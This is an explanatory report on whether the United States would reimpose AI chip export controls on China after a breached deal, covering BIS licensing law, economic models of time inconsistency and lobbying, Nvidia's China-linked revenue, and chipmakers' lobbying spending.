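# Chipmakers' China revenue and lobbying as obstacles to reimposing US chip controls

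## What does it mean to reimpose chip controls, and why might a government fail to do it?

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods or technology abroad without government permission. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep China from getting the fastest AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of these chips, and both want to sell more of them to Chinese customers.

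Suppose the United States and China strike a bargain over AI, such as a joint research project. As its part of the bargain, the United States grants chip relief, meaning any loosening of its limits on selling AI chips to China, and says it will cut off the supply if China breaks the agreement. Diplomats call this kind of quick return to earlier restrictions "snapback", a term best known from the sanctions clause of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. By the time China breaks the agreement, though, American companies may be earning billions of dollars a year from the sales, which would give them a strong reason to ask the government to hold off. Whether it would hold off depends partly on law, which is the simpler question, and partly on politics.

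### Who decides, and what a licence is

Congress gave the president most of the power over export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and unlike earlier export control statutes it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules and decides on licences. Congress can take the power back by passing a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes one bill, H.R. 6875, that would bar licences for certain chips to China unless Congress approved each one by joint resolution. Without such a law, the president and his officials decide whether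 to restore a control.

A licence allows one exporter to send a stated quantity of goods to named recipients for a stated use. *Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations on export licensing, sets out how applications are reviewed. BIS can refer an application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes through two interagency committees to a board chaired by the commerce secretary, and then to the president. The whole process must finish within 90 days, although time BIS spends waiting for information may not count. A licence normally lasts four years.

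The standard of review matters most to the applicant. Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses applications unless there is a strong reason to approve them. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" exports. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its merits. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved one class of chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

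Case-by-case review still heavily restricts exports, and officials can refuse a sale even when it meets every condition. The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, that its shipments to China will not exceed half of what it ships to users in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory will test the product before it ships. The Chinese recipient has to screen its customers for remote access, which is the use of chips over a network by someone who never receives the hardware.

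Reimposing controls could mean several things. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could go back to refusing individual applications. It could issue a new rule restoring the presumption of denial, which the 2018 act lets it do without advance notice or public comment; the January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. It could also revoke licences it had already granted. Part 750 lets it do this "without notice" and order a shipment already at sea to turn back. The exporter need not have done anything wrong. BIS's 2011 notice *Export Administration Regulations* gives a foreign policy interest as sufficient grounds, and a broken agreement with Beijing would surely qualify.

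On paper, an administration could stop the flow of chips to China within a day. It could not get back the chips already running in Chinese data centres, which limits what any cut-off can achieve. But if it failed to act, the more likely reason would be that it did not want to, since the law lets it move quickly.

### Which chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022, together with controls on the equipment for making advanced chips. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them to stop Nvidia from selling China the A800 and H800, slower chips it had built to fit under the 2022 limits. In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have extended licensing to the whole world,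 with countries sorted into tiers. It would also have covered the weights of some AI models, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster judges in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS has steadily expanded its controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

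A few Nvidia and AMD chips recur in this history. The H20 is a reduced-performance chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the 2023 rules. AMD's counterpart is the MI308. The H200 is a much stronger Nvidia chip of the Hopper generation, built for customers everywhere, and AMD's MI325X competes with it. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after Hopper.

The January 2026 rule separates these chips by total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. TPP is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip can move data to and from its memory. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second are eligible for case-by-case review. The H20 has a TPP of roughly 2,400 and the H200 one of roughly 15,800. The MI325X is just under the limit. A full Blackwell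 chip such as the B200 is well over it, and applications to send one to China still face a presumption of denial. Another law firm, Covington (2026), observed that the relief applies only to exports from the United States, while shipments of the same chips to China from third countries remain under the presumption of denial.

### Why a sincere threat can go unused

A threat to cut off chips is most useful before China defects. If Beijing believes the threat, it has a reason to comply, and if it complies, Washington doesn't have to act. If China defects anyway, the threat has failed to deter it, and carrying it out would still mean lost sales, angry companies and probably retaliation. Even a government that meant the threat may then reconsider and decide not to act.

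Economists call this time inconsistency. A policy can be worth promising in advance but no longer worth carrying out when the time comes. The standard treatment, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), defines a consistent policy as one that is, in each period, the best available choice given everything that has already happened. It shows that a government that always chooses this way can end up worse off than one bound by a rule, even if it has good aims and understands the economy perfectly.

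Two periods are enough to show it. Let p₁ and p₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ the decisions of everybody else, and V the government's overall objective. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on the p₂ they expect. A government that waits until period 2 and then picks the best p₂ will satisfy

∂V/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂p₂ + ∂V/∂p₂ = 0,

where X₂ is the function that gives people's period 2 decisions. A government that could bind itself in period 1 would set a longer expression to zero, with this term added on the left:

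∂X₁/∂p₂ · [∂V/∂x₁ + ∂V/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁].

The extra term is the effect of period 2 policy on behaviour in period 1. In the chip case, this effect is deterrence, the degree to which China's compliance depends on what it expects Washington to do after a breach. By period 2, China has already made its choice, so x₁ is fixed and the term drops out of the calculation.

Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. The government doesn't want houses built there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But everyone knows that once the houses are built, protecting them will be worth the money. So people build, and army engineers then put up dams and levees. This happens without corruption, short-sightedness or lobbying by builders. A government could likewise back down from a threat to reimpose chip controls without any lobbying from Nvidia, so anyone who blames lobbyists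 has to show that they changed the outcome.

The flood plain comparison slightly overstates the case for pessimism, however. Once the houses are there, the government gains nothing by refusing to build levees, but refusing to sell chips after a breach may well do some good, because it slows Chinese AI development even if the threat deterred nothing. The threat is empty only if that direct benefit is smaller than the drawbacks of refusing to sell.

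### What industry adds

*Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992), which the American Economic Review published in 1994, is the usual starting point for the political side of those costs. In their model, industries offer politicians contributions that depend on the trade policy the politicians choose. The politicians maximise a weighted sum of contributions and public welfare, and the weights determine how far policy favours an industry.

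In a later summary of their work, *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, Grossman and Helpman (2000) report that estimates from American data on trade barriers fit their model well and imply that the government puts a high weight on general welfare. Those estimates concern protection from imports, so they don't provide a figure for chip exports, but they are a reason not to assume that a large industry simply gets its way.

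Grossman and Helpman describe expertise as a second channel of influence. An industry knows its own business better than officials do, and it can use that knowledge to try to persuade them that a policy is good for the country. If Nvidia can convince officials that its sales to China help national security, it doesn't have to convince them that its revenue matters more. To outsiders, successful persuasion of this kind looks the same as a sincere disagreement about strategy, and sometimes the disagreement is sincere.

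Neither channel explains why relief already in force should be harder to remove than it was to obtain. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, offer one explanation: people are uncertain who will gain. Suppose a reform benefits 60 per cent of the population by 0.2 each and costs the other 40 per cent the same amount each. Winners making up 40 per cent of the population know in advance that they will gain. The other 60 per cent, made up of 20 per cent winners and 40 per cent losers, don't know which they will be. Each of them expects to lose about 0.067, so they vote the reform down, even though most of the population would have gained from it. If the reform is imposed anyway, the winners find out who they are and defend it. Fernandez and Rodrik point to South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, where business opposed the opening of trade and then became its staunchest defender.

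This explanation fits chips imperfectly, because Nvidia and AMD knew beforehand that they would gain from sales to China. Some other beneficiaries, such as suppliers, may discover their interest only later, but that seems less important. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) fits better. Coate and Morris question the usual account, in which interest groups form to defend a policy, by asking why a group strong enough to keep a policy was not strong enough to get it in the first place. Their answer is that companies invest to take advantage of a policy, and the policy is worth more to them once they have spent the money.

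In their model, a firm pays a cost s to move into the activity that the policy favours. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the policy makes this activity more profitable than the alternative by 10, and that s is 3. A firm that has not yet moved would pay up to 7 to obtain the policy, because it still has to pay to move. A firm that has already moved would pay up to 13 to keep it, because losing it would mean paying to move back. The gap is always 2s, so it disappears if moving costs nothing. This suggests that H20 sales should give companies a stronger interest in keeping exports legal than H200 sales do, because unsold chips designed for China have few other buyers, whereas a company can sell an H200 almost anywhere.

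Coate and Morris acknowledge that their result depends on the firm being the only one that lobbies. If the people the policy harms were also organised, they could outbid the firm. In the chip debate, they are partly organised, since Congress has many vocal China hawks.

*How Long Do Policy Changes Matter*, a study of more than 800 state policies that went to close referendums in the United States since 1900, found that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. But an export rule is much easier to undo than a state law that voters have approved, and American chip policy has changed direction several times since 2025, so inertia alone will not explain much of a failure to reimpose chip controls.

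### A rule for the decision

These pieces fit into one inequality. It is an illustration, and none of the papers above contains it. After a breach, the government reimposes controls only if

S > (w + t)R + C.

S is the security gain from cutting off the chips, as the government of the day sees it. R is the revenue that American chipmakers would lose. The political weight of that revenue is w. If w is 0.3, officials mind losing a dollar of company revenue as much as a direct cost of 30 cents. The government's share of the revenue is t, which is 25 per cent for the chips that BIS opened to case-by-case review in January 2026. Washington collects this share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. C is the cost of Chinese retaliation. S, R and C are amounts of money over the same period.

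Suppose w = 0.3, t = 0.25, C = $4 billion and S = $12 billion, all invented except the tariff rate, t. If chipmakers earn $5 billion from China, the right-hand side is 0.55 × 5 + 4, or $6.75 billion, which is less than S, so the government reimposes controls. If the relief lasts a few years and they come to earn $20 billion, the right-hand side rises to $15 billion and the government does not reimpose controls, even though the breach and its view of the danger are the same. The decision changes when chipmakers earn about $14.5 billion from China. Without the tariff, the right-hand side in the $20 billion case would be only $10 billion, and the government would reimpose controls.

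This arithmetic holds S fixed while R grows, but S should grow too, because more revenue means more chips, and cutting off a large flow does more for security than cutting off a small one. With the numbers above, if each extra dollar of sales added more than 55 cents to S, growing sales would make reimposition more likely. But a cut-off does nothing about the chips that China has already received, and this stock grows with every year of relief. By the reasoning of Coate and Morris, w may also rise as companies invest in the trade. Whether growing sales make reimposition more or less likely overall is an empirical question.

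S is also the term on which administrations differ most. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release that selling the chip to China under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He defended the sales as good in themselves rather than as a concession made for some other gain. An official who believes this puts a low, perhaps even negative, value on S and would decline to reimpose controls even if w were zero. A government that fears for its supply of Chinese minerals might decline because of C. So a failure to act after a breach would not, by itself, show that the chipmakers' influence was the cause. To establish the cause, one would also have to look at what officials knew, whom they met and what else they were bargaining over at the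 time.

### The threat and the assurance

A deal needs the US to promise both that controls will return if China breaches it and that they will stay off if China doesn't. Without the second promise, China has little reason to comply, since it may lose the chips either way.

The assurance is also time-inconsistent, as in Kydland and Prescott's example of patents. A government promises patents to encourage invention. Once the invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so the government is tempted to revoke the patent. Similarly, Washington might be tempted to stop chip sales once China had delivered its side of the bargain.

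The inequality also covers this case if S is lower when China keeps its word, say $6 billion instead of $12 billion. At $5 billion of revenue, cutting off the chips costs $6.75 billion, so Washington would punish a China that defects but not one that complies, as the deal requires. At $20 billion, it would punish neither. At $2 billion, the cost is only $5.1 billion, and Washington would reimpose controls even on a compliant China. The threat to punish defection and the assurance to leave a compliant China alone are both credible only while revenue is between roughly $3.6 billion and $14.5 billion. These numbers are made up, but with other numbers, higher revenue would still weaken the threat and strengthen the assurance. Chipmakers' lobbying against new controls therefore gives Beijing some assurance that Washington will keep its side of the deal.

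Frequent policy changes undermine both the threat to cut off chips and the promise to supply them. When Washington imposes controls and then drops them, Beijing learns that a cut-off may not last and that it can wait. It also learns that good behaviour does not secure the supply if Washington imposes controls when nobody has broken an agreement. The recent record has some of each. The administration halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In January 2026 it opened the way for the H200 while Congress was discussing limits on remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this combination as sending mixed signals. In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules again. At least one of the gaps seems to have been an accident.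 According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, the Commerce Department acknowledged in May 2026 that suspending the AI diffusion framework had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for more than a year.

People who expect a policy to be short-lived also behave differently while it lasts. Fernandez and Rodrik show that voters may reject a temporary reform they would have welcomed as permanent, because it will not last long enough to repay what they spend adapting to it. Chinese companies face a similar choice between building on American chips and paying to switch to domestic ones, and their government has been pushing them to switch. Covington noted reports that in January 2026 the government told several of them it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research. FDD argues that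 China is using the chips it does import to gain time to move more fully to its own. If so, S will shrink with each year of relief, because a cut-off does less harm to companies that can run their models on domestic chips.

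## How much do American chipmakers earn from China?

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. That was about 2 per cent of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. The revenue at stake in a cut-off therefore looks small for a company of Nvidia's size, but the figure covers only direct sales of one family of chips, at a time when both Beijing and Washington were restricting them. It excludes Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries and those that smugglers bring into China.

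### China's share in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 covers most of calendar 2025. The company used to assign revenue to countries by billing location, meaning where it sends the invoice. During fiscal 2026 it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculated the two previous years, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*. The table shows the headquarters-based figures beside those from its earlier annual reports. China includes Hong Kong throughout.

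| Fiscal year | Total revenue | China, by billing location | China, by customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9bn | $7.1bn (26%) | – |
| 2023 | $27.0bn | $5.8bn (21%) | – |
| 2024 | $60.9bn | $10.3bn (17%) | $12.3bn (20%) |
| 2025 | $130.5bn | $17.1bn (13%) | $25.0bn (19%) |
| 2026 | $215.9bn | – | $19.7bn (9%) |

By billing location, China's share of revenue halved between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025. Sales to China more than doubled in dollars, but sales elsewhere grew much faster. The newer method, which goes by customers' headquarters, gives higher figures, probably because it counts Chinese companies that are invoiced abroad. By that method, the share fell from 19 per cent in fiscal 2025 to 9 per cent in fiscal 2026. The 13 per cent figure for fiscal 2025 is based on billing location, so it is not comparable with the 9 per cent.

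Neither method isolates AI chips. Nvidia also sells gaming cards and other products in China, and computer makers headquartered there, such as Lenovo, build machines for customers worldwide. Nvidia could sell the H20 freely for less than three months of fiscal 2026. Licensed H20 sales after that had brought in only about $50 million by the autumn, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Nvidia's quarterly filing. So a good part of the $19.7 billion must have come from products that a ban on AI chips would not affect.

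Nvidia's forecast after the April 2025 H20 ban gives a better estimate of what its AI chip sales to China alone were worth. The company expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in a single quarter and forecast revenue of $45 billion without them, Barchart reported. Without the ban, H20 sales to China would therefore have made up about 15 per cent of that quarter's revenue.

Nvidia has since left this revenue out of its forecasts. For the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2 per cent, assuming it would sell no data-centre processors to China. Excluding the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales, actual revenue was $113.4 billion, still above the top of the forecast range. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, told investors in November that Nvidia had stopped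 shipping the licensed chips and expected to sell none in the following quarter. She did not explain why.

The 2 per cent share is a product of Chinese import policy as much as American export policy, and probably not of a shortage of willing buyers. AsiaOne relays reports that Washington approved ten Chinese companies and that several of them had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. If all ten had done so, and those chips accounted for the whole $2.4 billion, the price would be $24,000 per chip, which is believable. Roughly 600,000 more H200s, worth about $14 billion at that price, were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The share could rise quickly if Beijing approved them.

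### Chips that reach Chinese users through other countries

China-linked revenue is direct China revenue plus sales to data centres elsewhere that serve Chinese companies. Nvidia does not publish a figure for it, and the billing data are a poor guide. *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) reported that in the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia billed $2.8 billion to customers in China and $10.1 billion, or 22 per cent of its revenue, to customers in Singapore. Nvidia said that it almost always ships the products billed to Singapore somewhere else, and that customers based in the United States accounted for 99 per cent of the controlled data-centre computing revenue billed there. An invoice address in Singapore is therefore weak evidence of a Chinese buyer. Sales to American buyers can also be China-linked, since an American company can rent its chips out to a Chinese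 one.

Some of Nvidia's critics say that up to 20 per cent of its revenue is linked to China. Nvidia's own figures for fiscal 2024 and 2025, based on where customers are headquartered, come to about that share, although they include gaming cards. The claim is harder to believe for 2026, because 20 per cent of Nvidia's $293.6 billion revenue in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 would be almost $59 billion.

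Trade statistics capture some of the AI servers that reach China through other countries. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares Taiwan's recorded exports with China's recorded imports. Taiwan lists the country to which it ships a server, while China lists the country that made it, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese data. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, but servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much. The article estimates that $11 billion or more of these servers will reach China in 2026.

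Together with the licensed Hopper sales, that is a little under 5 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. This estimate is low because it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent. Nanos and colleagues also believe that the largest source of smuggled chips is re-export from the United States, but they give no public figure for it.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese AI companies get about 24 per cent of their computing power by renting chips in data centres abroad and 22 per cent from smuggled chips, according to Jung Seung-pil (2026) on the Korean news site iNews24. The institute expected the rented computing power to equal that of 1 million H100s, the first Hopper chip, by the end of 2026. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is $25 billion of hardware, which data centres bought over several years. Reaching $59 billion in nine months would require a great deal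 of smuggling that does not appear in the customs data. For 2026, 5 to 15 per cent seems a fairer guess.

The November 2026 rule requires a licence to rent large amounts of restricted computing power to Chinese companies. The investment bank Jefferies reportedly expects it to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue over the next year, or roughly 10 to 13 per cent of the $463 billion that four quarters like the latest one would bring in. The Institute for Progress had expected rented computing power to grow by the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s during 2027 if earlier trends continued. Jefferies' range therefore implies $24,000 to $34,000 of lost revenue per H100 equivalent. That is about what an H100 used to cost, and newer chips deliver more computing for the money, so the forecast looks high if it covers only Chinese rentals. It would make more sense if it included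 orders from data centres that serve a mix of customers and can't go ahead without the Chinese ones. Jefferies must also be assuming that Nvidia won't find other buyers for the chips.

Jefferies lowered its price target for Nvidia's shares from $300 to $250 on 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferies Cuts Nvidia Target to $250, $10 Above UBS' Figure* (2026). Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive the week before, so the cut doesn't reliably measure what the rule will cost.

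The early signs of damage are mostly at cloud companies. Customers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, by SemiAnalysis's count (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026), though only part of this money would have gone to Nvidia. Even before the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud customers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026), which suggests that some of them depended heavily on China.

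How much of the China-linked revenue belongs in R depends on which rule Washington restores. A ban on shipping H200s to China would not affect chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, but a licence requirement for remote access would. Smuggled chips are already illegal, so a new sales ban would put none of that revenue at risk unless enforcement also improved. Revenue from smuggled chips might even rise if companies that lose their legal supply turn to smugglers.

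### Other companies

AMD gets a larger share of its revenue from China than Nvidia does. In 2024 that share was 24 per cent, or about $6.2 billion. Most of this revenue comes from processors for ordinary computers and servers. When the United States restricted AMD's MI308 in 2025, the company estimated the lost sales at about $1.5 billion for the year.

Several other American firms depend on China much more. China was Intel's largest source of revenue in 2022, at about 27 per cent, according to Fortune (2023). Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones, earned just under half its fiscal 2024 revenue from customers headquartered in China. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which make the machines that chip factories use, each earned around 40 per cent of their revenue from China that year. But a return to tighter limits on AI chips would not block sales of Qualcomm's phone chips or most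 of Intel's processors. For these companies the main danger is Chinese retaliation (C in the inequality). They would have good reason to join Nvidia in lobbying against a cut-off if they expected Beijing to respond by punishing American firms in general.

### Are lost sales lost revenue?

If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, it loses little or nothing when Washington blocks sales to China, because other customers buy those chips. This argument was already plausible in 2023, when new US rules put up to $5 billion of Chinese orders at risk. An Nvidia spokesperson told Fortune that the controls would "not have a meaningful impact in the near-term".

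In the quarter after the 2025 H20 ban, Nvidia shipped no H20s to China and still took in $46.7 billion, more than the $45 billion it had forecast. In November, Nvidia (2025) quoted Huang as saying that "cloud GPUs are sold out"; GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia makes for AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia executives also told investors they could foresee $500 billion of spending on the company's most advanced chips by about the end of 2026.

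The evidence for 2026 is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July was $89 billion, 117 per cent more than a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, held steady at 75 per cent, so it wasn't cutting prices to find buyers. Quarterly revenue grew by 41 per cent in six months, so the 48 per cent growth in its stock of unsold goods and materials over the same period isn't a warning sign.

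However, strong demand for new chips does not guarantee buyers for old ones. The H20, made only for China, is the extreme case, and the ban forced Nvidia to write down unsold stock. It is less clear whether the H200 would find other buyers. Hopper chips brought in only about $2 billion worldwide in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. A year later, China alone spent more than that on licensed Hopper chips, at $2.4 billion. Either other customers had lost interest in Hoppers, or Nvidia had few to sell because it had moved production to newer chips. According to the same summary, the Hoppers already in data centres were fully in use, which favours the second explanation.

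Factory capacity is the easiest thing for Nvidia to redirect. With enough notice, it can order Blackwell chips instead of H200s and sell them in the United States. A sudden cut-off after a breach would give it no such notice and could leave it with H200s made for Chinese customers, a painful but temporary loss.

Resale also depends on what is holding the industry back. According to VectorShift, Nvidia's executives named power, financing, memory and manufacturing as the constraints. If memory or manufacturing is the bottleneck, chips are scarce and Nvidia can sell them to another buyer. If the bottleneck is power or financing, other customers may be unable to take more chips even though they want them. By August 2026 Nvidia was arranging partnerships with investment firms to raise over $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure, which suggests that it did not expect its customers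 to pay for everything themselves. If that money dried up and a glut of chips followed, China could become the buyer Nvidia most needed, and Nvidia would presumably lobby more urgently against a cut-off.

The inequality's political weight, w, should apply only to revenue that chipmakers cannot replace, but the government loses its 25 per cent tariff, t, on every chip that no longer goes to China. In the earlier example with $20 billion of sales, the right-hand side was $15 billion and the government did not act. If chipmakers can resell 80 per cent of those chips at the same price, they lose only $4 billion, and the right-hand side falls to 0.3 × 4 + 0.25 × 20 + 4, or $10.2 billion. This is less than the $12 billion security gain, so the government reimposes controls. In a sellers' market, then, lost tariff revenue (here $5 billion) can count for more than the industry's weighted losses (here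 $1.2 billion).

Chipmakers also face a longer-term loss that resale does not make up for. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* reported that Kress warned some years ago, when China supplied 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, that a ban would mean "a permanent loss of an opportunity" for American industry. A Chinese company that moves to Huawei's chips may not come back when Nvidia has chips to spare.

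### What a joint AI project could add

Relief on the scale of a joint AI project would probably go well beyond the H200s that Washington approved in 2026. In August 2025 Huang, who had an interest in a high number, valued the Chinese market at $50 billion for the year if Nvidia could offer competitive products there. A more recent figure is higher. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano 2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese customers had expressed interest in more than six million Nvidia graphics cards, worth nearly $70 billion at list prices. These were not firm orders. The average is less than $12,000 per card, far below the price of an H200, so most of the interest must have been in smaller products.

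If Nvidia's other sales stay at their latest level, about $454 billion a year, $50 billion from China would be 10 per cent of the total, and $70 billion would be 13 per cent. Either would leave Nvidia less dependent on China than in fiscal 2022, before the first broad controls, when China's share was 26 per cent. To reach that share again, China would have to spend about $160 billion a year, more than three times Huang's estimate of the whole Chinese market.

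In dollars, though, R would be far larger than in 2022, when Nvidia's entire annual revenue was about $27 billion. How much of the $50 billion Nvidia would lose in a cut-off depends on the market at the time. While chips are scarce, some of the project's supply would be chips that other customers wanted, and those customers would buy them if Washington ended the sales. If Nvidia had instead expanded production to serve China, it would have to find new buyers for $50 billion of chips a year.

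## How do chipmakers lobby for China sales, and how strong are their arguments?

Nvidia spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying in 2025, nearly eight times the $640,000 it spent in 2024, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, took the figures from companies' mandatory lobbying reports. The 2025 total is small relative to Nvidia's revenue, which averaged about $4.95 million every twelve minutes in fiscal 2026.

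### What the companies spend

Nvidia did not resume federal lobbying until December 2022, two months after the first broad chip controls, according to Issue One. Judging by Issue One's totals, Nvidia spent only about $600,000 on lobbying from then through the end of 2023.

Nvidia spent about two-thirds of its 2025 lobbying money in the second half of the year, which began in July, the month the government reversed its ban on the H20. It spent $1.9 million in the third quarter, its first quarter above $1 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and $1.46 million in the fourth, according to the investor data service Quiver Quantitative. That leaves about $1.6 million for the first half, when the government imposed the ban. Registered lobbying therefore looks like a poor explanation of the reversal. Much of the later money probably went on lobbying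 Congress, which was considering new limits. In its fourth-quarter report, Nvidia listed the annual defence bill and the Chip Security Act, a bill aimed at chip smuggling, among the subjects of its lobbying.

The table compares Nvidia with other technology companies. The 2026 figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | April to June 2026 |
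|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3m | almost $6m |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6m | $5.3m |
| Microsoft | $10.1m | about $3m |
| Nvidia | $4.95m | $1.25m |
| OpenAI | $2.99m | $1.2m |
| Anthropic | – | $1.97m |

Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia spent less than a fifth as much as Meta, and less than TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance spent $8.3 million that year, while the US government was trying to force it to sell TikTok.

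*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the Washington watchdog POGO, puts the combined lobbying spending of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 22 per cent on the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, higher than the $4.4 million total from Issue One's figures. The gap may come from outside lobbying firms such as BGR Government Affairs, which file their own reports on their work for Nvidia. Nvidia is a mid-sized spender on either count.

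Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD both lobbied on changes to the export rules in early 2026 without spending much more than before. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that by September they were asking the administration to remove or soften limits on chip sales to China in the next defence bill.

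Companies also lobby through their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association. In January 2025 the association urged the Biden administration to leave the AI diffusion framework to the next administration. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime member of the association's board, helped direct its lobbying, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push*. CBS put the cost of the effort to preserve sales to China at nearly $10.5 million. That total is uncertain because Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find the source of about $3.7 million of it.

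### Access

CBS's sources also said Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes BIS. If so, the calls may well have mattered more than the money.

Jensen Huang's access was even more unusual. *Who are the winners and losers from the Jensen Huang affair* (Eyal, 2026) describes him as the only chief executive who could sit in the Oval Office and, within days, board Air Force One in Alaska on its way to a summit with Xi Jinping. Issue One also lists him among the executives the administration has brought into its policymaking. Eyal wrote during the short period when Huang had left Nvidia, and judged that the company had lost its political connections when he left.

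The effect of a meeting is easy to overstate. In early April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, that cost $1 million a head. The White House then dropped its plans to restrict the H20, as Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025) reported. The administration banned the chip later the same month, so if the dinner affected the policy at all, it delayed the restrictions by only a few days.

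Chipmakers can also please a president who wants more American factories by investing in them. In June 2026 Huang attended the ground-breaking for Coherent's factory expansion in Sherman, Texas. Nvidia has invested in Coherent, but it needs the optical parts that Coherent makes, so it would have had a reason to invest even if it wanted nothing from the president.

The chipmakers' allies in government are also harder to classify than critics suggest. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, supported selling weaker chips to China. Issue One found that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. These investments gave him a reason to want the American AI industry to do well, but less reason to want chips to go to China, because many AI companies have to buy or rent the same chips and would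 benefit from fewer competing buyers.

### Who lobbies on the other side

Coate and Morris's result depends on nobody lobbying against the companies, but Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, does. It spent over 50% more on lobbying than Nvidia between April and June 2026. Its lobbyists met members of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, and export controls were among their main subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic also lobbied on cybersecurity and AI safety standards, so only part of that money went toward opposing chip sales. It also has a commercial interest in opposing them, since it competes with Chinese AI companies.

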